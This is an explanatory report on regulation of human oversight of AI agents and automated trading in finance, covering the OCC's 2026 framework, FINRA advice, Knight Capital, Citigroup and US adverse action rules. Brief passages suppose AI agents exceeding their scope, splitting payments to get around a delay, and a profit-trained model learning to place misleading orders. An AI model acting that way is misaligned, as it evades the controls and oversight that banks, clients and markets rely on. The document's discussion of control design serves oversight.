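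The same law softened a duty that already applied to every provider and deployer. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but this doesn't bind lenders until December 2027. Until then, anyone who wants to challenge a lender for using untrained overseers has to rely on the GDPR or on financial regulation.

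### The American framework for "super intelligence"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its bank examiners assess how banks use AI. The bulletin announcing it is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term comes from a recent executive order, and the OCC uses it for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A system need not be especially powerful to fall under the term, and one of the OCC's examples is a simple agent that follows fixed rules.

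The framework fills a gap in bank regulators' guidance. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve revised their guidance on model risk management, a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring its models, but excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing (American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). The guidance still covers conventional credit-scoring models, so the framework is more relevant once a bank lets a language model or an agent do part of the work.

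It has sixteen components, ranging from cybersecurity to internal audit. The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. When a bank sorts its uses of AI by risk, the OCC suggests that it consider the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much power to act the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

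The example is persuasive because a faulty rule in the simple agent moves money out of an account before anyone has looked at the transaction, while an invented figure in the sophisticated model's memo has no effect until a colleague reads and believes it. But the comparison holds only while the model is used just for drafting. Once underwriters begin to approve loans based on its memos, it influences credit decisions, and the bank should reassess its classification.

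Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that a bank may consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, how easily the bank can explain the result, what permissions the system has, and what other systems depend on it. The framework also offers a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and defines each tier. The OCC presents both as illustrations, so a bank can keep its existing tiers.

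Suppose the hypothetical lender is a national bank that gives one agent three tasks: summarising bank statements for underwriters, asking applicants for missing documents, and paying out approved loans. A mistake in a summary does no harm until an underwriter relies on it. An unnecessary request for documents wastes some of the applicant's time. But money paid into the wrong account may be gone within minutes. Under the OCC's factors, paying out loans carries the highest risk, although the same model performs all three tasks. The bank could reasonably monitor the first two and have a person approve each payout.

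Making human oversight one of the factors in a risk classification is circular, because the classification also helps determine how much oversight a use needs. A bank could add a nominal approver, classify the agent as lower-risk because a person approves its actions, and then cite that classification to justify lighter controls. It can avoid this by first classifying each use as if nobody were supervising it, and lowering the class only when it has evidence that the supervision works.

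### Two kinds of control

The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop much as Baum and Laux do. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a human on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The OCC seems to have put a human in the loop for the framework itself. Its staff prepared it with the help of AI, and a person then "reviewed, edited, and approved" it.

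Practical ability is the harder requirement to meet. An employee with full authority to stop a payments agent can't prevent payments that went out at 3 a.m. if she first sees the alert at 9 a.m. The damage depends on how fast the agent acts and how long the fault goes unnoticed. If an agent makes 50 payments an hour and a fault takes three hours to find, it will have made 150 payments by the time someone stops it. Better monitoring shortens the delay, and a cap on payments per hour reduces the number made during it.

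According to the OCC, a bank may match the level of human involvement to the potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume of the use. High volume is a reason to require approval first, because an agent that acts thousands of times a day can do a great deal of damage before anyone notices. But nobody can carefully approve thousands of actions a day, as the lender's reviewers found with 6,000 refusals a month. A bank may do better to limit what such an agent can do than to choose between approving its actions and monitoring them.

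The framework imposes none of this on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner therefore could not cite a bank for ignoring the framework itself. Its wording is also permissive, saying that a bank "may" document an agent's limits and that controls "could" become stricter.

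In practice, a bank would be unwise to ignore the framework. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and Morrison Foerster advises that it shows banks what examiners may consider, including the degree of human oversight. The OCC also still expects banks to operate safely, soundly and lawfully. If an unsupervised agent sent millions of dollars to the wrong accounts, an examiner could treat that as an unsafe practice without mentioning the framework.

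### Better Markets' objections

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made three main criticisms of the framework on 23 November 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

Better Markets says the OCC does not address the risk of an AI model rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain a refusal. The compliance component of the OCC's framework does note that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, and that the technology's opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. A US lender must therefore still give a refused applicant specific reasons, whatever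 system it uses. But the framework gives examiners little help in deciding what counts as an adequate explanation of a language model's credit recommendation. Better Markets would guarantee an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and require independent audits of lending models.

Better Markets also objects that the framework omits a basic principle of bank supervision, that the board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. According to Morrison Foerster, under the OCC's governance component the board and senior management may set a risk appetite for AI, name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and receive information on material uses. But these steps are optional, and deciding who is accountable for what is different from being responsible for the result, so Better Markets is right that the wording is weak. The omission probably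 does not relieve any director of responsibility, though, because the framework supplements existing governance practices rather than replacing them.

The third complaint is that the framework is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate risk category. Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability, said that this affects the limits and controls that banks build. In its summary, the OCC instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it (the amount of AI risk they are willing to accept). The governance component, however, suggests that the board may establish one. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a bank may do more than is required, but they encourage different approaches. Two banks could therefore follow the framework faithfully and end up with quite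 different limits.

The OCC has a reason for not making AI risk a separate category. AI can worsen existing risks, such as the risk of lending to people who cannot repay, and a bank that moved all such problems to an AI department might separate them from the staff who understand lending. Without a separate category, however, there is a danger that nobody adds up the effects. If one outside model supports lending, fraud detection and customer service, a single fault could affect all three, and each department might report only a small problem. The OCC suggests tracing how AI risk passes between categories but does not require banks to add it up.

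### Keeping agents away from money

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, takes a more concrete approach to agents in its oversight report for 2027. A quarter of its member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can go beyond their intended scope and that invented facts can compound as an agent works. It is also concerned that firms may have limited ability to audit what an agent did. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, lists the practices it suggests:

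- giving an agent narrow access to the firm's systems
- keeping it out of systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts
- recording its activity in detailed logs
- making clear who has the authority to shut it down

Unlike approval and monitoring, the first two work even when no one is paying attention. Suppose a broker's agent reads a client's emails and concludes that she wants to sell her shares. If the agent cannot reach the trading system, it can only pass the request to an employee, who must place the order. A person therefore has to act before the trade happens, even though the firm never programmed an approval step. The employee may still trust the agent too much, but entering an order is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "approve" on one that is already filled in.

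Access limits count as supervision in Baum and Laux's sense only if someone revisits them. The logs make this possible, because a reviewer can see from them whether an agent keeps trying to open files outside its task or staff have gradually widened its permissions. They also help the firm work out afterwards which step went wrong. Shutdown authority matters most when time is short, because the agent keeps running while managers work out which of them must authorise a shutdown.

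These are suggested practices, not new rules, and a firm that followed them strictly would lose much of the expected benefit of agents. An agent that cannot trade, pay or change an account can research, draft and recommend, but it cannot complete a client's request. Firms that want agents to do more will need another way to limit possible damage, such as a cap on the value of each transaction. Such a firm could still start from the list and record why it gave an agent each additional permission and what protection it put in place instead.

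### Does checking each output work?

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, said that human oversight of individual outputs was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that they wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used the technology. The FSB's consultation on the use of AI in finance also lists human oversight and agentic AI among the areas of risk, according to Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*.

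Suppose an agent prepares a loan recommendation in five steps, from reading the payslips to writing the summary, and gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, all five steps are right only about 90% of the time. When the agent misreads the applicant's income at the first step, the summary may still look normal, and the reviewer at the end would have to go back to the payslips to notice the error. Someone responsible for the whole process could have the income figures checked as they came in and find out why the agent misreads a certain kind of payslip. This is also why Merkeviciute wants checks at several points along the chain.

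Making someone responsible for the process does not by itself stop a particular payment. Prior approval is most justified when an action is costly and hard to undo, because monitoring can then only reveal losses that have already happened. A suitable design would require approval only for those actions.

For example, suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets one in a thousand wrong. Of the 10,000 payments, 9,800 are for €1,000 or less and 200 are for €50,000 or more. If errors are equally common in both groups, the bank can expect about ten wrong small payments a month, worth at most €9,800 in total. It can expect a wrong large payment only once every five months, but those errors average at least €10,000 a month. The large payments make up 2% of payments but more than half of the money at risk.

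If the bank has 100 hours a month for approvals, it can spend half an hour on each of the 200 large payments. If it reviewed all 10,000 payments, it would have 36 seconds for each. Reviewing only the large payments is clearly better, provided that the bank monitors the small ones and can recover some of them. The bank also needs to limit the total paid to any one recipient, because otherwise a fraudster, or an agent working around a delay, could split a large payment into many small ones.

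Credit refusals are harder to sort in this way. A lender can withdraw a refusal, which favors monitoring, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy. The size of the loan is a poor guide to how much the refusal hurt her. Wrong refusals are also hard to detect. A customer whose payment has gone missing will usually call the bank, but the lender's default figures don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. Monitoring therefore needs to include a search for wrong refusals, for instance by having underwriters reassess a random sample without seeing the scores.

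The officials' doubts are therefore a reason not to rely on approval alone, but they do not rule out using it. The reliability of approval depends on how well reviewers detect errors in practice.

### How much autonomy UK firms give their agents

Most UK financial firms have so far avoided the riskiest uses. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 196 firms, 105 of which answered detailed questions about agents. As DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports, 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms described their agents' autonomy in four ways, and a firm could report more than one:

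| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Agents that communicate automatically with customers were more common, at 16%, or 34% including planned uses. Most UK firms thus already keep agents out of the kinds of system that FINRA would block them from accessing.

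More than twice as many firms had agents that act within predefined rules as had agents that need approval for certain actions, so the low figure for broad autonomy does not mean that people approve most of what agents do. Predefined rules control agents in advance, and how much protection they give depends on how narrowly the firm writes them. A rule that lets an agent reset a password is much narrower than one that lets it refund any charge a customer disputes.

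The survey covers only the firms that answered, and the regulators do not present it as a full assessment of the sector. Its figures on governance are less reassuring than those on autonomy. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. DIGIT also reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and that 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. If a firm lets an agent act within preset rules, does not monitor it and cannot see how the supplier's model works, nobody approves the agent's actions beforehand and nobody is in a position to stop them.

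## When does poor supervision of automated trading make a firm liable?

Brokers let software send orders without a person approving each one long before AI agents were available, and regulators have punished some of them for supervising it badly. The two best-documented cases, at Knight Capital in the United States and Citigroup in London, involved conventional software. They still matter for AI because the SEC and FINRA have each said that a firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI to advise retail investors, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025).

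In the United States, a firm's liability for poor supervision of automated trading comes mainly from three rules. FINRA requires a supervisory system, the SEC's market access rule requires automatic limits on orders, and the Securities Exchange Act penalises a failure to supervise someone who broke the law. A firm can violate FINRA's rule or the market access rule even if none of its employees did anything illegal.

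### A system for supervising people

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every member firm to have a system for supervising "each associated person", which broadly means the people who work for it. The system must be "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules, and the firm has final responsibility for supervision. The firm must write procedures, assign each registered person to a registered supervisor, and make reasonable efforts to check that its supervisors are qualified. A registered principal, who is a senior supervisor, must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities unless the firm is too small to avoid it.

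The words "reasonably designed" set a standard for the supervisory system, not its results. One bad trade does not necessarily mean a broker has broken the rule, and a broker may have broken it without any bad trades if its procedures could not have caught one. Suppose a broker's procedures require a supervisor to review each trader's orders at the end of the day, and the firm then replaces 40 of its 50 traders with a program that sends two million orders a day. The procedures still work for the ten remaining traders, but nobody can read two million orders a day, so the firm needs a different way to supervise the program's trading.

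Because the rule is about people, FINRA (2016) proposed that anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm should register as a securities trader, along with anyone who supervises that work from day to day. The requirement took effect on 30 January 2017, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21*. A registered programmer needs a named supervisor, just as a trader does.

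*How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026) describes a securities lending case in which FINRA took a similar position. Updates to an Interactive Brokers algorithm made it rely on borrowers returning shares that they did not return. More than 800 times, this created or worsened a shortage of securities that the firm had to keep segregated, for a total of about $30 million. The person who devised and approved the updates led a team of about 20, none of whom were registered, and was not registered either. The firm's procedures also did not explain how to find or fix such shortages. Interactive Brokers accepted a censure and a $475,000 fine. A human had approved every change to the algorithm, but FINRA objected that no registered person was directly involved.

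### Limits that work before the order goes out

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

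The controls must reject the order before it reaches the market. The rule also requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of trades, but reviewing trades afterwards doesn't replace the controls. Suppose a faulty program buys $1 million of shares a second at a broker with a $50 million limit. An automatic limit would stop it after 50 seconds, while an employee who needed three minutes to notice the problem and shut the program down would stop it only after it had bought $180 million of shares.

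The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave them to the customer whose orders it carries. It must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the broker carried out the review.

The rule does not require a person to approve orders. People set the limits in advance and review them, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory supervision. The chief executive's certificate adds a reason to take the review seriously, because a named person has to sign for the result.

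### Failing to supervise "another person"

Congress created the failure-to-supervise violation in 1964, after the SEC had asked for milder sanctions than suspension and for power to act against individual employees. The step was unusual because, according to Fanto (2021), neither the common law of agency nor company law made supervisors directly liable for failing to control the people under them.

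Under Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* in the U.S. Code), the SEC can censure a broker, restrict its business, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration if it "failed reasonably to supervise" another person under its supervision who violated securities law. A companion provision lets the SEC sanction individual supervisors and bar them from the industry.

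The same subparagraph contains a defence with two conditions, and a supervisor must meet both:

- There were procedures, and a system for applying them, that one would reasonably expect to prevent and detect such a violation as far as practicable.
- The supervisor reasonably carried out the duties that the procedures imposed, and had no reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with them.

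A manual alone does not meet the condition on procedures, because there must also be a system for applying them. If the manual requires supervisors to read a daily report of unusual orders but no one has set up the report, the defence fails. The procedures must also suit the violation. Even careful review of employees' emails does little to prevent or detect an unauthorised change to a trading model. But the phrase "as far as practicable" protects a firm if an employee hid a violation so well that no workable procedure would have revealed it.

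Whether a supervisor meets the defence's condition on conduct depends heavily on warning signs. In a penny-stock case, the SEC found that two brokers had done nothing about repeated warnings of possible illegality in their customers' accounts, and that their supervisor did not qualify for the defence. Automated systems produce many more warnings than people do, and keep a record of them. A supervisor who receives a log each morning showing that traders dismissed every alert will find it hard to argue that they had no reason to suspect a problem.

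It is not always clear who the supervisor is. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, that depends on whether someone has enough responsibility or authority to affect the conduct of the employee who broke the law. At a firm that trades by algorithm, the head of the trading desk may understand the rules but have no authority over the engineers, while the engineers' own manager may never have read them.

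The provision is hard to apply to software because it applies only where "another person" commits a violation. The statute uses "person" for human beings and firms, and a program is neither, so the SEC cannot accuse a broker under it of failing to supervise a trading program. The SEC has to find someone whose own conduct broke the law, such as the programmer who wrote the code or the trader who chose the settings.

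Two Sigma, an investment manager, knew by March 2019 that many employees could change the settings of its live trading models without review or approval. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one of them made unauthorised changes to 14 models. Some funds gained over $400 million more than they should have, while others fell short by about $165 million, which Two Sigma later repaid. It settled the SEC's charges for $90 million in January 2025, and these included a failure to supervise that employee, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025). The case arose under investment adviser law, not broker law, but it shows that a firm can be charged with failing to supervise an employee who changes an algorithm's settings, even if the algorithm then runs as configured.

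Suppose a broker trains a model to maximise profit, and the model learns to place and cancel orders in a way that misleads other traders. Nobody intended or noticed this. Many rules against manipulation depend on intent, so perhaps no human has violated them. If so, there was no violation for a supervisor to prevent. The SEC might reply that the firm itself committed the violation, but a desk supervisor does not supervise the firm.

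This gap probably helps individual supervisors more than firms. A brokerage firm must still comply with Rule 3110 and the market access rule, which apply to its own systems whether or not an employee broke the law. The two-part defence does not cover violations of those rules, because the statute limits it to the failure-to-supervise charge. As firms replace traders with software, their liability will depend more on how they designed their controls and less on how managers watched employees.

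### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software error cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

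In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant the new code to replace the old, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to discover the fault.

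When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. The router sent millions of child orders for 212 customer orders, resulting in four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

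Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The SEC found fault with almost every layer of control:

| Control | What the SEC found at Knight |
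|---|---|
| Installing code | No written procedure for the router, and no check by a second technician |
| Unused code | No test of Power Peg after the 2005 change, and no rule requiring one |
| Router output | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Capital limits | No firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically |
| Monitoring | A screen with no automatic alerts, which did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
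| Emergencies | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market |
| Reviews | No consideration of what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Written description | Incomplete, with an important trading desk missing until July 2012 |
| Chief executive's certificate | It confirmed that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied |

The lack of an automatic capital limit probably mattered most, because such a limit would have worked whatever the cause of the error. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the router. Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic block would have stopped the router within about a second.

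The SEC treated the faulty certificate as a violation even though it was an honest drafting mistake. The chief executive believed that he was certifying compliance, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Knight was also liable for breaking the rules on short selling, although nobody at the firm had decided to do so. Its router sold shares that Knight did not own without marking the sales correctly or arranging to borrow the shares.

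Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its systems. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under the market access rule. The SEC did not charge Knight with failure to supervise, and it is hard to see whom it could have named as the violator, because forgetting to copy a file to a server is not in itself a breach of securities law.

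### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

Unlike Knight, Citigroup's London broker had a person between the software and the market. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

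The screen hid the mistake by showing the trader a value of −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. The system should have multiplied the units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so it used −1 instead. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible, and reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then gave the value of the remainder as about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

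Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion and began to sell the rest in small pieces. Further automatic controls suspended most of the orders after they had started trading. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk system, saw that the position was far from what it should have been, and went back to find the error. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by about 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

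In Baum and Laux's terms the trader was a gate, since no order could reach the market without those two clicks. The regulators nevertheless found Citigroup's controls inadequate, and it is easy to see why. The trader was checking their own work, and expected to see the number 58 million. The pop-up mixed serious warnings with routine ones, and nobody had to read them before proceeding. The one soft warning about the size of the whole basket did not give a figure, because of the same missing price data. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) concluded that the pop-ups were of limited use as a control because traders could click through them "with ease". (The authority, or PRA, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and large investment firms in the UK.)

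The FCA accepted that a well-designed pop-up warning gives a trader a chance to pause and review an order, but it regarded a hard limit on the total value of a basket as the primary protection against this sort of mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but no one had introduced one in London. The limit would have cancelled the whole order, though it would not have caught every typing error. An order for $3.9 billion would have passed even though it was 67 times the intended size. To catch errors of that size, a firm still needs lower limits on individual shares or a check by a second person who did not write the order.

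Citigroup also had staff monitoring trades in real time, but they did no better. The team responsible for the desk had been understaffed for a year. It was on leave that morning and had handed its duties to another team at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader placed the order. The second team did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, its members called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A third team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team reported the problem by email at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

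Only the person who made the mistake caught it, by looking at a figure from a different system. This suggests that a second source of information may help a reviewer more than another request to confirm the first one.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, in the PRA's first action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). The FCA started from 15% of the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got its hard limit, rather than from the loss. It cut that figure by 45% after weighing factors such as Citigroup's disciplinary record, its repairs and the PRA's penalty, then by a further 30% because Citigroup settled early. Under this method, each additional year without the control increased the fine, although the faulty order was live for less than 15 minutes.

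American rules also allow traders to override warnings, but a firm has to keep track of the overrides. In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000 under the market access rule and the exchange's own supervision rule. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing the soft blocks its traders overrode. Some of its limits were also too loose. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, one limit let orders in shares priced above $50 stray 5% from the market price, when the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3%, and the firm gave no reasonable explanation for the difference. The weak controls were enough for a fine, and neither account of the case mentions a disastrous trade.

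### What the two firms had in common

One disaster began with a technician and the other with a trader, but both firms were liable for much the same reason. They relied on people to notice and stop problems that only an automatic limit could have stopped in time.

Neither firm could plausibly argue that such a limit was impracticable, because each already had one elsewhere. Citigroup had one in New York, and one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a profit-and-loss limit. Both firms also had warning from earlier mistakes. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Citigroup's London broker lost $2.7 million in May 2018 after a mishandled order. The PRA repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls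 from 2018 onwards, and described the later failures as "all the more egregious" for that reason. A firm that knows about a weakness and leaves it in place has little chance of persuading a regulator that its system was reasonable.

Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss, while Citigroup's two fines totalled £61.6 million, more than the $48 million it had lost. The PRA's earlier warnings and the British practice of basing fines on revenue probably explain much of this difference. Both UK fines were for the firm's failures, and the personal liability of its managers is a separate matter.

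### The EU's list of controls

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in a set of laws called MiFID II, are more specific than the American ones. In its notice on Citigroup, the FCA summarises what they require of a firm:

- testing a system fully before using it, and putting it into use or substantially changing it only with the authorisation of someone whom senior management has designated
- limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they go out
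- real-time monitoring of all the firm's trading for signs of disorder
- a "kill" function that can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately
- enough trained staff, including compliance staff who can reach the people able to use the kill function
- a yearly self-assessment and validation report

Each of these corresponds to a failure in the two cases. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems separately but had never followed an order through all of them, so nobody discovered how a mistake in the first would pass through to the last. A kill function might have saved the trader several attempts at cancelling. It would have helped Knight too, but only if someone had been willing to use it before knowing the cause. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and the firm had given them no guidance on when to stop looking and disconnect.

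MiFID II also makes a firm fully responsible for systems it outsources. It requires people to test the system, set its limits, watch it and be able to stop it but, like the market access rule, does not require a person to approve each order.

### No penalty yet for unsupervised AI trading

No enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 has come to light over an AI system that traded or gave investment advice without adequate human supervision. The securities lawyers Sallis and colleagues reviewed the leading American cases on AI and algorithms in June 2026, and none of those cases fits that description. FINRA's enforcement work that month still centred on advice that was not in the customer's best interest, trade reporting and money laundering, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026).

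Two of the cases in the lawyers' review involve AI more directly than Knight or Citigroup. Delphia, an investment adviser, paid $225,000 after claiming to use AI on its clients' data when it had never used the data, so there was no system to supervise. Brex Treasury used a machine-learning model to help screen account applications. The firm had developed the model with data from venture-backed and medium-sized companies but applied it to small businesses, without reasonable procedures for testing whether it still worked. FINRA alleged that Brex approved hundreds of potentially fraudulent accounts, some automatically and despite clear warning signs. The account holders attempted more than $15 million of transactions with deposits that never settled. Brex accepted a $900,000 fine.

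The Brex case is the best indication of how FINRA might treat an AI trading system. FINRA's main complaint was that the firm had not validated its model for new customers, and this complaint would have applied even if an employee had confirmed each approval. FINRA's *Key Challenges* also applies Rule 3110 to AI tools and suggests that being able to explain a model may be particularly important when it makes decisions autonomously. Firms told FINRA that their compliance, audit and risk staff would generally want to understand a model before the firm used it.

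The lack of cases is weak evidence of how well firms supervise AI. Some brokers may have no AI agents in their trading systems to supervise, because they are following FINRA's advice to keep them out. Enforcement is also slow. Knight settled 14 months after its error and Citigroup two years after, while Two Sigma settled more than three years after the first unauthorised change to its models. If an AI agent placed a disastrous series of trades in late 2026, the penalty might not be public until 2028 or later.

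## When are lenders and insurers liable even though a person reviewed the decision?

Lenders and insurers have duties that good supervision does not satisfy, whereas a broker accused of supervising its trading badly can often defend itself by showing that its controls were reasonable. A US lender must give a refused applicant the true reasons, and in some cases it can be liable if its refusals disproportionately affect one racial group, even if nobody intended this. A reviewer's approval does not correct false reasons or unequal effects. In health insurance, policies and some state laws require a doctor to make certain decisions, and patients have sued over whether a doctor's signature is enough.

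### What counts as a specific reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application must normally send an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for the lender to say that she did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Both reasons apply to nearly everyone a scoring system refuses, so they do not explain her particular refusal.

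The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. For scoring systems, Regulation B's official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the hypothetical lender operates in the United States with a threshold of 580, and an applicant scores 540:

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
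|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 155 | −5 |
| Share of card limits in use | 80 | 120 | −40 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| Income relative to debts | 135 | 115 | +20 |
| Loan default rate at her college | 85 | 105 | −20 |
| Total | 540 | 590 | −50 |

The lender should therefore state in the notice that she uses too much of her card limits and that former students of her college default too often. The second reason may seem unfair to her, but the commentary requires a lender to disclose an actual reason even if the applicant cannot see its relevance.

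Suppose a reviewer must sign the refusal, and her screen shows the score and the application form but not this table. She notices that the applicant started her job four months ago, agrees that the loan looks risky, and enters "length of employment" as the reason. The notice is wrong because the model did not use length of employment. An applicant who believed it might wait a year before reapplying, even though paying down her cards could have gained her the 40 points she needed.

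A notice is not accurate just because the reviewer sincerely thinks that a short time in a job justifies a refusal. Under the commentary, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score led to the refusal, the lender must give scoring factors, not an explanation that a person thought of afterwards. If she passed on score but a reviewer refused her, it must give the reviewer's reasons. If a middling score sent her to a reviewer who refused her, it must give reasons from both stages.

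In this scorecard the points add up, so the lender can look up the reasons. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. High card use might matter a lot for someone with a new account but hardly at all for someone with an old one. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution by a separate method, and two reasonable methods can rank the factors differently. The reviewer can't find the reasons by reading the file more carefully, because the file doesn't show how the model used the information in it.

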